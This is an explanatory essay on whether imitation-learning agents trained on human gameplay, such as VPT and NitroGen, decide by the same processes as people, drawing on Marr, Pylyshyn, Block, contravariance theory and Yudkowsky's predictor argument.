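# Do imitation agents that behave like people also decide like people?

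## What imitation agents are, and what deciding like a person means

An imitation agent is a computer system trained to choose the actions that people took in recorded situations. The recording might pair a driver's steering with the view of the road, or a player's key presses with the picture on the screen. The idea dates from the late 1980s, when ALVINN, an early self-driving system, mapped camera images directly to steering commands. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe how it spread to robotics, health care and text generation, and list video games among the main testbeds today. Games are useful for this because they are safe and repeatable, and because people publish a great deal of recorded play.

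An agent that has learned from human play tends to look human when it plays, but it may not decide as a human does. Someone playing a shooting game listens, remembers, guesses and gets bored, while the agent turns an array of pixels into probabilities over buttons. The two could press the same buttons equally often through quite different processes. Researchers disagree about how much similar behavior reveals about how an agent decides, partly because "like a person" can mean several things.

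### How an imitation agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each available action. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network with millions or more adjustable parameters. Imitation training adjusts those parameters until the probabilities fit a record of what people did.

The plainest way to do this is behavior cloning, which treats the task as ordinary supervised learning, the kind of training that teaches a network to label photographs. Each recorded moment $t$ supplies an observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the person took. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a project of the AI company OpenAI, write the objective for a recording of length $T$ as

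$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives the person's actual action, given everything observed up to that moment. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

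A penalty of this shape is lowest, on average, when the policy's probabilities match how often people take each action. Suppose that players in some recurring situation turn round 70% of the time. A policy that gives turning a probability of 0.7 incurs an average penalty of 0.61 per moment, the lowest possible. A probability of 0.5 raises the average to 0.69, and 0.99 raises it to 1.39, because the policy is then badly wrong in the 30% of cases where the player did not turn. So a well-trained clone that draws its actions at random from its own probabilities will turn, and blunder, about as often as people do, at least in situations like the recorded ones.

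The behavior cloning formula contains only the person's actions and the agent's observations. It leaves out what the person heard, wanted or expected, unless that shows in the observations. Behavior cloning doesn't try to infer the goal behind the actions, as the related method of inverse reinforcement learning does.

### Where the recorded actions come from

Most gameplay video on the internet has no record of the player's inputs, so a viewer sees the character jump but not the key press. Baker and colleagues addressed this for Minecraft, a game of gathering and building in a world made of blocks, by having contractors play while software logged every key press and mouse movement. They trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each moment of a video, on 1,962 hours of this play.

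Inferring a past action is much easier than predicting the next one, because the inverse dynamics model sees the frames after the action as well as those before it, while the policy has to act before the later frames exist. If the view swings left between two frames, the mouse moved left, whatever the player intended. On contractor play held back from training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement. The OpenAI team then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, filtered from about 270,000, and trained a policy to imitate the labeled play. Torabi and colleagues had earlier paired an inverse dynamics model with a cloned policy, but they trained the two together. The OpenAI team trained the inverse dynamics model once, on human play, and then held it fixed, so the labels no longer depended on how well a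 partly trained policy explored the game.

Labels can also be read from the screen. Some players run software that draws a small gamepad in a corner of their video, with each button lighting up as they press it. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such footage. Their system finds the drawn gamepad by comparing the picture with about 300 templates, crops it out, and passes it to a network that reads the buttons and stick positions. Checked against true controller logs, the network got 96% of button states right and accounted for 84% of the variance in stick position. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on cloning play in the shooting game Quake, points out that the network reads a picture of the controller and infers nothing from the motion of the game, so these are not inverse dynamics labels.

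The NitroGen policy learns from a different penalty, a squared error instead of the logarithm. In its training, called flow matching, the network starts from random noise and learns which way to shift it to arrive at the next 16 recorded actions. The aim is still to act as the players did.

Magne and colleagues masked the on-screen gamepad that showed the player's button presses in the training video, because the policy could have fitted the record by copying those presses while ignoring the game. They also dropped every stretch in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because a policy trained on all the footage predicted "do nothing" too often. The remaining 40,000 hours, from more than 1,000 games, show people acting considerably more often than they really do, so the human record that a clone copies depends partly on how it was prepared.

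### Four kinds of likeness

The easiest resemblance to measure is in action statistics: how often an agent and a person take each action, how long they stay in each place, how much they collect in an hour. Cloning aims at this directly, though it doesn't always get there. In an hour of Minecraft OpenAI's contractors made 5.44 crafting tables on average, and the cloned model made 0.19. (The contractors were proficient players, so some of that gap may reflect a difference between them and the people in the videos.)

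An agent may also have the same information as a human player. NitroGen's policy has less, because it receives a single small frame at a time, while a player also hears the sound and remembers the last ten minutes. A bot can also have information that a player lacks, such as the positions of opponents behind walls. Information that only one of the two has is called privileged information.

Two players with the same information can still act on different cues. A feature of the situation is a cue if changing it alone changes what the agent does. Cloning is prone to learning the wrong cue, because a feature that merely accompanied the human's action can predict it just as well as the feature that prompted it. This error is called causal confusion, and copying the lit buttons would have been an example.

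An agent may also share a person's computation, meaning the steps that lead from cue to action. Two chess players might notice the same threat and play the same move, even though one chose it by looking three moves ahead and the other by recalling a similar position.

As a working definition, an agent acts for human-like reasons in a given kind of situation to the extent that it uses information a person in its place would have, responds to the same cues as people do and about as strongly, and gets from cue to action through similar intermediate steps. The agent doesn't have to be conscious or able to state its reasons. It doesn't have to deliberate either, since a human player who spins round at a noise usually hasn't. The likeness is a matter of degree, and it is fair to judge it against how much people differ from one another, since two players rarely rely on exactly the same cues.

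### Levels of analysis and kinds of equivalence

Cognitive science has a standard way of separating what a system does from how it does it. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description, and he used a cash register as an example. The top level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules people accept for a bill (the order of the goods makes no difference, a returned item cancels its price) define addition. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child adding with a pencil, for example, may use the same algorithm as the register.

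The argument over imitation agents is about the upper two levels, since nobody expects a brain and a computer chip to match at the bottom one. Marr held that the levels are only loosely tied, so someone can know that a device adds without knowing how it adds. But he thought experiments could provide evidence about the middle level, the algorithm, because different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. His evidence came from work with Tomaso Poggio on how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. They had proposed two algorithms for the same computational task, and experiments on human perception counted against the first and favored the second.

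Two related terms come largely from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. In *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn treats the question of when processes count as strongly equivalent as one for experiment. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller defines strong equivalence exactly. Every intermediate state in one procedure must have exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever the first procedure steps from one state to the next, the second must step between the counterparts.

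Buller borrows an illustration from Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It might be computing

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n$$

or it might finish by adding $2n - n$ in place of $n$. The two rules agree on every number there is. But the second passes through a doubling and a subtraction that the first never makes, so the rules are weakly equivalent and not strongly equivalent.

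Any computable mapping can be computed by indefinitely many algorithms, so a list of inputs and outputs cannot show which one is running. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, describes the further evidence that Pylyshyn had in mind. One kind is timing. If a calculator takes steadily longer to compute 9 × 1, 9 × 2 and 9 × 3, it is probably adding nines. Another kind is intermediate results, which are visible on an abacus but take ingenuity to measure in a sealed device.

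People leave traces of this sort too. Buller cites a 1966 experiment in which Sternberg showed subjects up to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. Subjects took longer to answer when the list was longer, but they were no faster when the digit came early in the list, which suggests that they went through the whole list even after finding the match. A program that stopped at the match would give the same answers more efficiently, but it would not search the list the way people do.

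Strong equivalence is a strict standard, and two people might well fail to meet it with each other. The working sense of human-like reasons requires less. Weak equivalence is stricter than it sounds, because "the same inputs" covers every possible input, including those no one has recorded. An agent can match human action statistics in ordinary play and still be far from weakly equivalent to people.

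### Two ways to guard a corridor

In the machine learning paper *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) describe an agent as having two policies, a distinction that helps to locate where two agents that behave alike differ. The recognition policy takes the previous internal state, the last action and the new observation, and gives a probability for each possible new internal state. The decision policy turns the internal state into an action. An observer records only the observations and the actions that result from the two policies together. Jarrett and colleagues stress that nothing useful about the agent's inner workings can be inferred from this record without some assumption about how the agent plans.

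A constructed example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. In a shooting game, a person guards a corridor, facing away from the entrance. An enemy who comes near always makes audible footsteps, and nothing else sounds like them. The person turns round on hearing footsteps. A bot doing the same job reads the enemy's coordinates from the game's memory and turns when the distance is short. Both make mistakes, turning in 70% of the rounds with an enemy near and in 10% of the others, and the timing of their turns is the same.

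We can't tell them apart from logs of normal play, however long, because footsteps and nearness always occur together. When the sound is muted, the person still has other cues, such as a shadow on the wall or a sense of when attacks usually come, and turns in 50% of the rounds with an enemy near, while the bot turns as often as before.

| | Enemy near, sound on | No enemy near, sound on | Enemy near, sound muted |
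|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Bot | 70% | 10% | 70% |

With 100 muted rounds for each, a gap of 20 percentage points is about three standard errors, so an afternoon's experiment can detect a difference that would not show up in any quantity of logs.

The person and the bot could have identical decision policies here, each turning at the same rate once its internal state amounts to "enemy close". Their recognition policies differ, and muting the sound disturbs only the person's. The result also means that the two were never weakly equivalent, because they agreed only on the inputs that normal play supplies. The same test would catch a bot that relied on footsteps alone, since its turning rate would drop to 10%, well below the person's. A bot that dropped to 50% would have passed, but we still wouldn't know how it got from sound to turn.

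Training could easily produce the wrong bot. If the recorded observations include both the sound and the coordinates, a policy that uses the sound and one that uses the coordinates have the same loss on every round in the data. The loss is a sum over recorded situations, so it constrains the policy only in those situations. The same is true of Flanagan's numbers. A learner given only the inputs 1 to 5, with the outputs 1 to 5, could fit them perfectly with either the rule "return the input" or the long formula. At input 6, the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 126.

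A network's design and training method make some such rules easier to learn than others, and the network often learns the simpler one. But that preference does not come from the human record, and nothing guarantees that it favors the rule people use. In the corridor, a pair of coordinates may well be simpler to learn from than a soundtrack. Engineers know the practical side of this problem as covariate shift, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count among the main weaknesses of behavior cloning. The agent makes a small error and reaches a state that the training data did not contain, where it makes a larger error that takes it even further from anything a person was recorded doing.

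## The view that close resemblance is evidence of a shared process

Infinitely many policies fit any record of human play, just as infinitely many rules fit a list of numbers. Someone can accept this and still think we can learn a good deal about how an agent decides from its close resemblance to people. Training reaches a policy through small adjustments, with a limited network and limited data, rather than picking at random from all the policies that fit. When the human behavior is rich and varied, training may be able to reach only a few policies that reproduce it. We know that the human way of deciding can produce such behavior, because people produced the record with it.

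### Hard tasks and few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike those systems are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. They count task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. Almost any network can tell a square from a circle on a gray background, and there are many different ways to do it. Sorting photographs of real scenes into 1,000 kinds of object is much harder, because the network has to separate similar objects while ignoring changes of angle and distance.

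Part of this is true by definition, as Cao and Yamins acknowledge. If everything that solves A also solves B, then A can't have more solutions than B. But a small set can still have very different members, so the claim that the remaining solutions resemble one another needs evidence. Cao and Yamins draw theirs from research on vision. Networks trained only to label photographs, without any neural data, predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Untrained networks did worse, and so did idealized models with perfect information about each object's category. Cao and Yamins think it would be close to a miracle for the trained networks to predict this activity if they had nothing important in common with the brain.

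They say we should expect two systems to reach similar solutions to the extent that the systems perform the same task with the same resources, and different solutions otherwise. This condition matters a great deal for game-playing agents.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of the principle into theorems about pairs of networks. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if the individual units pair off, each matching its partner up to a change of scale. Weak alignment looks much easier to achieve. But each unit also puts its activity through a bend, for instance by replacing negative values with zero, and a linear map can't smooth a bend away. So if two networks agree linearly at one layer and again at the next, the units whose bends make a difference must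 correspond. In the first of those layers,

$$\text{share of units that match} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of bends that any successful network must use there. A task that forces the use of 600 units out of 1,000 guarantees that at least 60% of them match. A task that needs only 50 guarantees 5%.

According to a further theorem, if two networks agree linearly at a late layer and neither has redundant units, their units also match in the earlier layers, apart from rare exceptions. That would be close to Buller's strong equivalence. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains and trained networks are free of redundancy in the required sense, and whether training favors the exceptions. The theorem also requires the two networks to correspond on every input in the task, which is far more agreement than an agent shows by turning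 round as often per hour as people do.

Some experimental evidence supports the general trend. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. Harder tasks made the networks' internal dynamics more similar across training runs, even though their weights became more different.

### Predicting behavior by modeling its source

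Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, similarly argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next piece of a text well enough means understanding the reality that led to it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. In NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he said that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". The same reasoning should apply to gameplay. A player who has just heard footsteps acts differently from one who hasn't, so a policy that keeps track of what the player has probably heard will predict the next action better. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, has raised similar hopes.

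A large language model can't simply memorize its training text. In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 30 to 100 times less space than the text it was trained on. Gilestro also describes a network that Karvonen trained on only the written moves of chess games. The network's internal activity contained the position on the board and an estimate of the players' skill. The skill estimate is more interesting here because skill is a trait of the people who chose the moves and isn't part of the rules of chess.

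A model can represent a cause without sharing it, though, just as a coach can foresee a nervous player's mistakes without being nervous. Training for prediction also favors a model of the source only where that model lowers the loss. In the corridor, a policy that can read the enemy's coordinates gains nothing by modeling what the player hears. Sutskever told Patel in a second interview, in November 2025, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He didn't retract his earlier claim, but the remark is some evidence against it, because a network that had captured the process behind human behavior ought to cope with new situations about as well as people do.

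### The charge of a double standard

We credit other people with reasons based on what they do, without inspecting the process behind their behavior, and we often do the same for animals. Gilestro objects that many people won't do this for machines. In the mimicry trap, someone who is sure that a certain kind of thing can't have some capacity sees behavior that would count as evidence of that capacity in anything else, then redescribes the behavior as imitation to preserve the original belief.

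Gilestro describes bumblebees that watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. On their own turn, the bees rolled the closest ball, even though they had seen a more distant one moved. Skeptics, according to Gilestro, still attribute such findings to reflex. Gilestro asks these skeptics to say what evidence would change their minds. Their answer has to describe a test that someone could run, apply equally to people and animals, and stay fixed once the results are in.

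That seems a fair demand, and a skeptic about the corridor bot can meet it by muting the sound and comparing the turning rates. But Gilestro is asking whether machines are intelligent, in the sense of reaching goals flexibly in many environments. An octopus might be intelligent in this sense while working quite differently from us. Gilestro lists objections about how a system works, rather than what it does, among the warning signs of the trap (though a single such objection can be sound). Such objections are relevant here because whether an agent decides as people do is a question about how it works.

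The comparison with people and animals also leaves out biology and training. Two people have the same senses and much the same nervous system, so a shared process is likely even without evidence from their behavior. Nobody trained the bumblebees to imitate people rolling balls, but designers optimize an imitation agent to resemble people, which makes the resemblance less surprising whatever process produces it.

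### How much a match should count

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the agent shares the human process, in the working sense of using the same information, cues and similar steps. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that it uses a different one, and $M$ the observation that its behavior matches. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(D \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(M \mid D)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(D)}$$

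The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the match is under a shared process than under a different one. If it equals 1, even an exact match is no evidence for either.

Suppose we start by giving a shared process a 20% chance. An easy match with human behaviour might be that the agent turns round as often per hour as people do, in play similar to the training data. A demanding match might be that its turning rate changes as people's does when someone mutes the sound, dims the lights or moves the entrance, even though the training data includes none of these changes. The numbers below are invented.

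| | Easy match | Demanding match |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if the process is shared | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a match if the process differs | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 20 |
| Probability of a shared process after a match | 23% | 83% |
| Probability of a shared process after a mismatch | 6% | 9% |

Passing the easy test is only weak evidence that an agent has a human-like process, because cloning would probably produce the match without one. Passing the demanding test is much stronger evidence, even though an agent with a human-like process would fail it 40% of the time. Failing the easy test is slightly stronger evidence against a human-like process than failing the demanding one.

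Easy matches are not independent of one another, because one training run on one set of records produces them all. Ten independent matches, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability from 20% to about 60%, but ten from the same run should raise it less. A demanding match can also become an easy one if the designers add muted and darkened rounds to the training data. The two chances might then rise to 0.90 and 0.60, and a match would raise the probability from 20% to only 27%.

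Gilestro also uses Bayes' rule, and puts evidence about a system's design and training into the prior. For an imitation agent, the training must also affect the likelihoods, because it determines how surprising a match would be under a different process. For Cao and Yamins, the networks' match to monkey neurons is such good evidence because nobody had trained the networks to produce it. In these terms, the contravariance principle is the claim that $P(M \mid D)$, the probability of a match given a different process, is small when the task is hard, and someone in the mimicry trap treats the likelihood ratio as 1 for every possible match.

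### Do separately trained networks converge?

If hard tasks have few solutions, networks trained separately should come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence came from pictures paired with captions. For each pair, they compared the items a vision network placed nearest to the picture with those a language model placed nearest to the caption. The overlap was greater for more capable models.

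*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size alone can raise similarity scores. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance resemblances can appear. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer networks, and researchers usually report the best pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, scores that compare the whole arrangement of items mostly no longer rose with network size. Networks still resembled each other in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart those items were.

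*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues from this that the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for real representation. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the trend can disappear because the correction is applied to the best score over all layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its sign. They consider the question of global convergence open. They also traced Koepke and colleagues' finding that neighbor agreement collapses on larger sets of items at least partly to the measure, since the ten nearest items in a larger set lie closer together, which makes the test finer.

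Networks seem to agree increasingly about what is similar to what. This somewhat supports the few-solutions premise, but the evidence only compares networks with each other, and they could be converging on a solution that people don't use.

### Do better networks become more human?

For a while, vision networks came to resemble primate vision more closely as they became more accurate. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has stopped and in places reversed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the match with monkey neurons improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy and explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the best match declined. They then tested hundreds of networks, 111 of which had reached human-level accuracy. EVA-02,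 a 2023 network that surpassed people, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

The researchers also had people play an online game called ClickMe, in which they highlighted the parts of a picture they considered useful for recognizing the object. The researchers then compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The most human-like network explained about half of the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply among the more accurate networks, which had begun to rely on background textures and even labels in the image.

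*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), by contrast, reports a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to brain activity, consistent from small networks to very large ones. Both findings can be true, because the correlation may be positive across all networks while the trend turns down among the best-matching ones, which Linsley and colleagues traced. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes the relation as flattening at high accuracy, and cites studies in which people and networks still agreed little on individual images despite the networks' better overall performance. Yamins and Nayebi offer a different defense, that some similarity measures penalize harmless duplication of features. This doesn't help much here, because the neural comparisons in question used linear fits, which can give duplicates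 less weight.

Outside object recognition, scale often brings models closer to people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, finds that larger language models tend to predict human brain activity better. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that larger models of images and text are closer to human judgments of similarity even before they are tuned to match them. Agents trained to imitate human game players also rely more on what is on the screen as they are scaled up.

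The difference may come from what the training rewards. Training rewards a classifier for every correct label, including those it gets from a watermark. Once a task requires more accuracy than people have, a human-like process is no longer among the solutions, however few there are. Training rewards a language model or a cloned player for doing what people did, including their mistakes, so the human process remains a solution as long as the model has the information to run it. Linsley and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. When they trained networks to match the ClickMe maps as well as the labels, the networks made more human-like choices and matched monkey neurons better.

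### Few solutions for whom?

Cao and Yamins's condition, that both systems have the same task and resources, often fails in games. NitroGen's policy can't hear footsteps, so it couldn't guard the corridor as a person does even if training favored that solution. A bot that reads coordinates, by contrast, can use every solution a person can and many easier ones, so it may have many options on a task that leaves people with few.

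Much of what looks like human strategy also compensates for human limits. A person needs around a fifth of a second to react, so a good player learns where attacks tend to come from and aims there in advance. A bot that can respond within a single frame doesn't need to anticipate, and a bot with perfect memory doesn't need the rules of thumb that people use to keep track of a fight. A clone of human play will reproduce the outward signs of these limits, such as turning late, but it could do so with a simple delay.

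Designers can restore some of the pressure by giving the agent a player's view, hearing and reaction time. Cao and Yamins suggest also making the network no larger than the task requires, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. These measures block the shortcuts that designers have thought of, but a large network trained on thousands of hours of play may find others.

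## The view that matching outputs leaves the process open

Muting the sound exposes the bot that guards the corridor by reading coordinates. But a machine might match a person in every possible situation, and then no test of its behavior could expose it. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that even such a match would leave open how the machine decides. Some of their arguments show only that a different process could produce the same behavior. Others make the much stronger claim that we should expect a different process in a system trained on human data.

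### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be exactly alike in what they do and in what they would do in any other circumstances, yet only one of them be intelligent.

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Passing it once proves little, because people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, only 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. So Block gives his opponents a tougher standard that doesn't depend on a judge. For the sake of argument, he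 defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He calls it a capacity rather than a disposition so that a paralyzed person, or a clever person playing dumb, still counts as intelligent.

He then describes a machine that meets this standard. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and stores them in the machine. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of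 a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer. If they worked out exactly what she would say in every case, the machine would share all her conversational dispositions without any of her thinking. It would be weakly equivalent to her, at least for an hour, but not strongly equivalent.

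The same trick works for a machine that moves around. Block imagines Martians whose eyes deliver a grid of black and white dots. They can see only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so programmers could list those too. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* adapts the example to a computer that runs a human body from spreadsheets. The computer finds the row for the body's current sensory state, sends the muscles the signal in the next cell, and opens the sheet listed in the third cell. Those spreadsheets are a policy in the sense used for imitation agents, since they turn observations into actions.

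Block doesn't think a mind has to work as a human one does to be intelligent. He imagines Martians whose behavior is indistinguishable from ours but whose psychological mechanisms are very different, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. An imitation agent could likewise be intelligent without deciding as people do.

### How large the table would be

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

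$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

The programmers could save space by storing just one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of conversations would then depend only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it would still be $10^{750}$, far more than the about $10^{80}$ particles in the observable universe.

A lookup table is no easier to build for vision, since a black-and-white picture of only 20 by 20 dots can take $2^{400}$ forms, or about $10^{120}$. At 20 frames a second, the 70,000 hours of Minecraft video that Baker and colleagues labeled come to about 5 billion frames. Most possible pictures would never come up in a game, but a table of recorded frames would still lack an entry for nearly every new frame.

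Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, not feasible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing conceivable could have that capacity without being intelligent. His argument gives us no reason to think that any trained agent is a lookup table, and the arithmetic is a good reason to think that none is. In terms of Bayes' rule, Block shows that the probability of a match given a different process, $P(M \mid D)$, is above zero even for the most demanding match possible, but not that it is large enough to worry about.

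### What compression rules out

A real network can't store a response to every situation, so it has to compress by finding rules that each cover many situations. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that intelligence consists in avoiding the kind of exponential growth that storing every response would involve. Block's paper discusses a version of this point that the philosopher Daniel Dennett put to him, that intelligence may be the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer.

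Block answers that this concedes psychologism, because the new definition places a condition on the inner process. He adds that people might not meet that condition either, since our brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to get through the conversations we actually have.

The point about compression is a strong defense of real networks against comparison with Block's machine. It is much weaker as evidence that they work as people do, because the shortest rule that produces a behavior may not be the one people use. The corridor bot, for example, only has to compare a distance with a threshold.

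Ben-Yami (2005) raises a different objection to Block's example in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it is unintelligent, so the example supports a kind of behaviorism. Block had already considered two ways the machine's behavior might fall short. A table written last year contains nothing about this year's news, and any table runs out once the conversation exceeds the length its programmers planned for. Block replied that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, and that people can't talk forever because they die.

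Even if Ben-Yami is right, behavior doesn't reveal the process. He cites Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. Someone who accepts this can agree with Block that many different processes might produce the same behavior. They disagree about whether the difference matters to psychology. The difference does matter if the question is whether an agent reaches its choices as a person would.

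### The actress who plays your mistakes

Block also describes a machine that uses a theory of your psychology and a description of your current mental state, rather than an enormous table, to deduce what you would do next. Suppose someone asks for your favorite philosopher, and you think for a moment and answer "Heraclitus". The machine deduces that you would say this and produces the sound. Block doubts that deducing a person's thoughts amounts to having them, though he admits his argument is incomplete.

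This machine's process is much closer to yours than the table's is. Its descriptions might pass through the same steps as your thoughts, in the same order, and respond to the same cues. So it could meet the working definition of human-like reasons even if Block is right that it doesn't think.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, uses a similar distinction to reach a bolder conclusion about language models. He accepts Sutskever's idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it, but argues that predicting a process can be harder than carrying it out. For example, anyone can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that processes the line from left to right gets the product first and must factor it to predict the primes, which is extremely hard for large numbers. A model may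 also have to predict a passage that took its writer days, using a fixed amount of computation per word.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your errors can play you on stage, errors included, without being prone to them herself. Similarly, a clone in the corridor that fails to turn for 30% of approaching enemies might have detected all of them and predicted that a person would miss some. In that case, we could infer little from its humanlike error rate about what it had noticed.

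The behavior cloning loss gives this some support. Suppose a policy contained a perfect copy of a player who turns at random in 70% of cases. The policy runs the copy once and assigns a probability of 0.99 to whatever the copy does. The copy and the real player make separate random choices, so they agree in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, of cases. The average penalty is

$$0.58 \times 0.01 + 0.42 \times 4.61 \approx 1.94$$

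A policy that always gives turning a probability of 0.7 has a penalty of only 0.61. Training therefore favors policies that work out the odds of a choice over policies that make the choice. But a policy might differ from the player only at the last step. It could weigh the footsteps and recent events just as the player does, and then output 0.7 where the player's choice becomes a matter of chance.

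Some predictors carry out steps that the people they predict don't need. The chess network that Karvonen trained estimated the players' skill, but a chess player can choose a move without estimating their own rating.

Yudkowsky concludes from this that the training task is different from the task of being a human, and harder, so it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking the way people do. Unlike Block, he makes a claim about what is likely.

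### Does a harder task lead to a different mind?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a language model is best thought of as a predictor, and that a nearly perfect one would think very differently from us. But he argued that the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say or by predicting it.

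In a shooting game, one agent might calculate an enemy's path by its own method and then adjust the result to look human. Another might find the enemy by following the steps a human player would. Both could have the same loss, even though only the second uses its prediction of human behavior to find the enemy.

Christiano proposed a way to find out which is happening in a language model by comparing two forecasts of how a news story will turn out. The model makes the first forecast directly. It reaches the second by predicting what a person would write while thinking through the story step by step. To the extent that the second forecast is better, the model's ability depends on copying human steps, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they work for people. He expected each method to do better in some respects, since the model has picked up a great deal about news stories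 that people don't know. A perfect predictor would have almost no use for the human steps, but he considered the question empirical for systems well short of perfection.

Other commenters disputed the inference that a harder task produces a different kind of mind. One imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which makes the game extremely hard. But a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about codes. We can therefore infer little about how a trained system with a mediocre score works from what a perfect score would require. A later review, posted under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, added that an argument that a system thinks differently should depend on its task being different rather than harder.

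Another commenter pointed out that human brains also predict what their senses will deliver next, and that this task has no upper limit either. On this account, people and language models differ in the data they predict, their architecture and the limits on their computation. Those differences could make a network think less like a person or more like one. When computation is limited, the most efficient way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to emulate the process that causes them. If players turn late because they are busy searching a body for ammunition, tracking their attention helps a policy predict when they will turn late. But if they turn late at random, the policy can't predict when, and a fixed error rate is enough.

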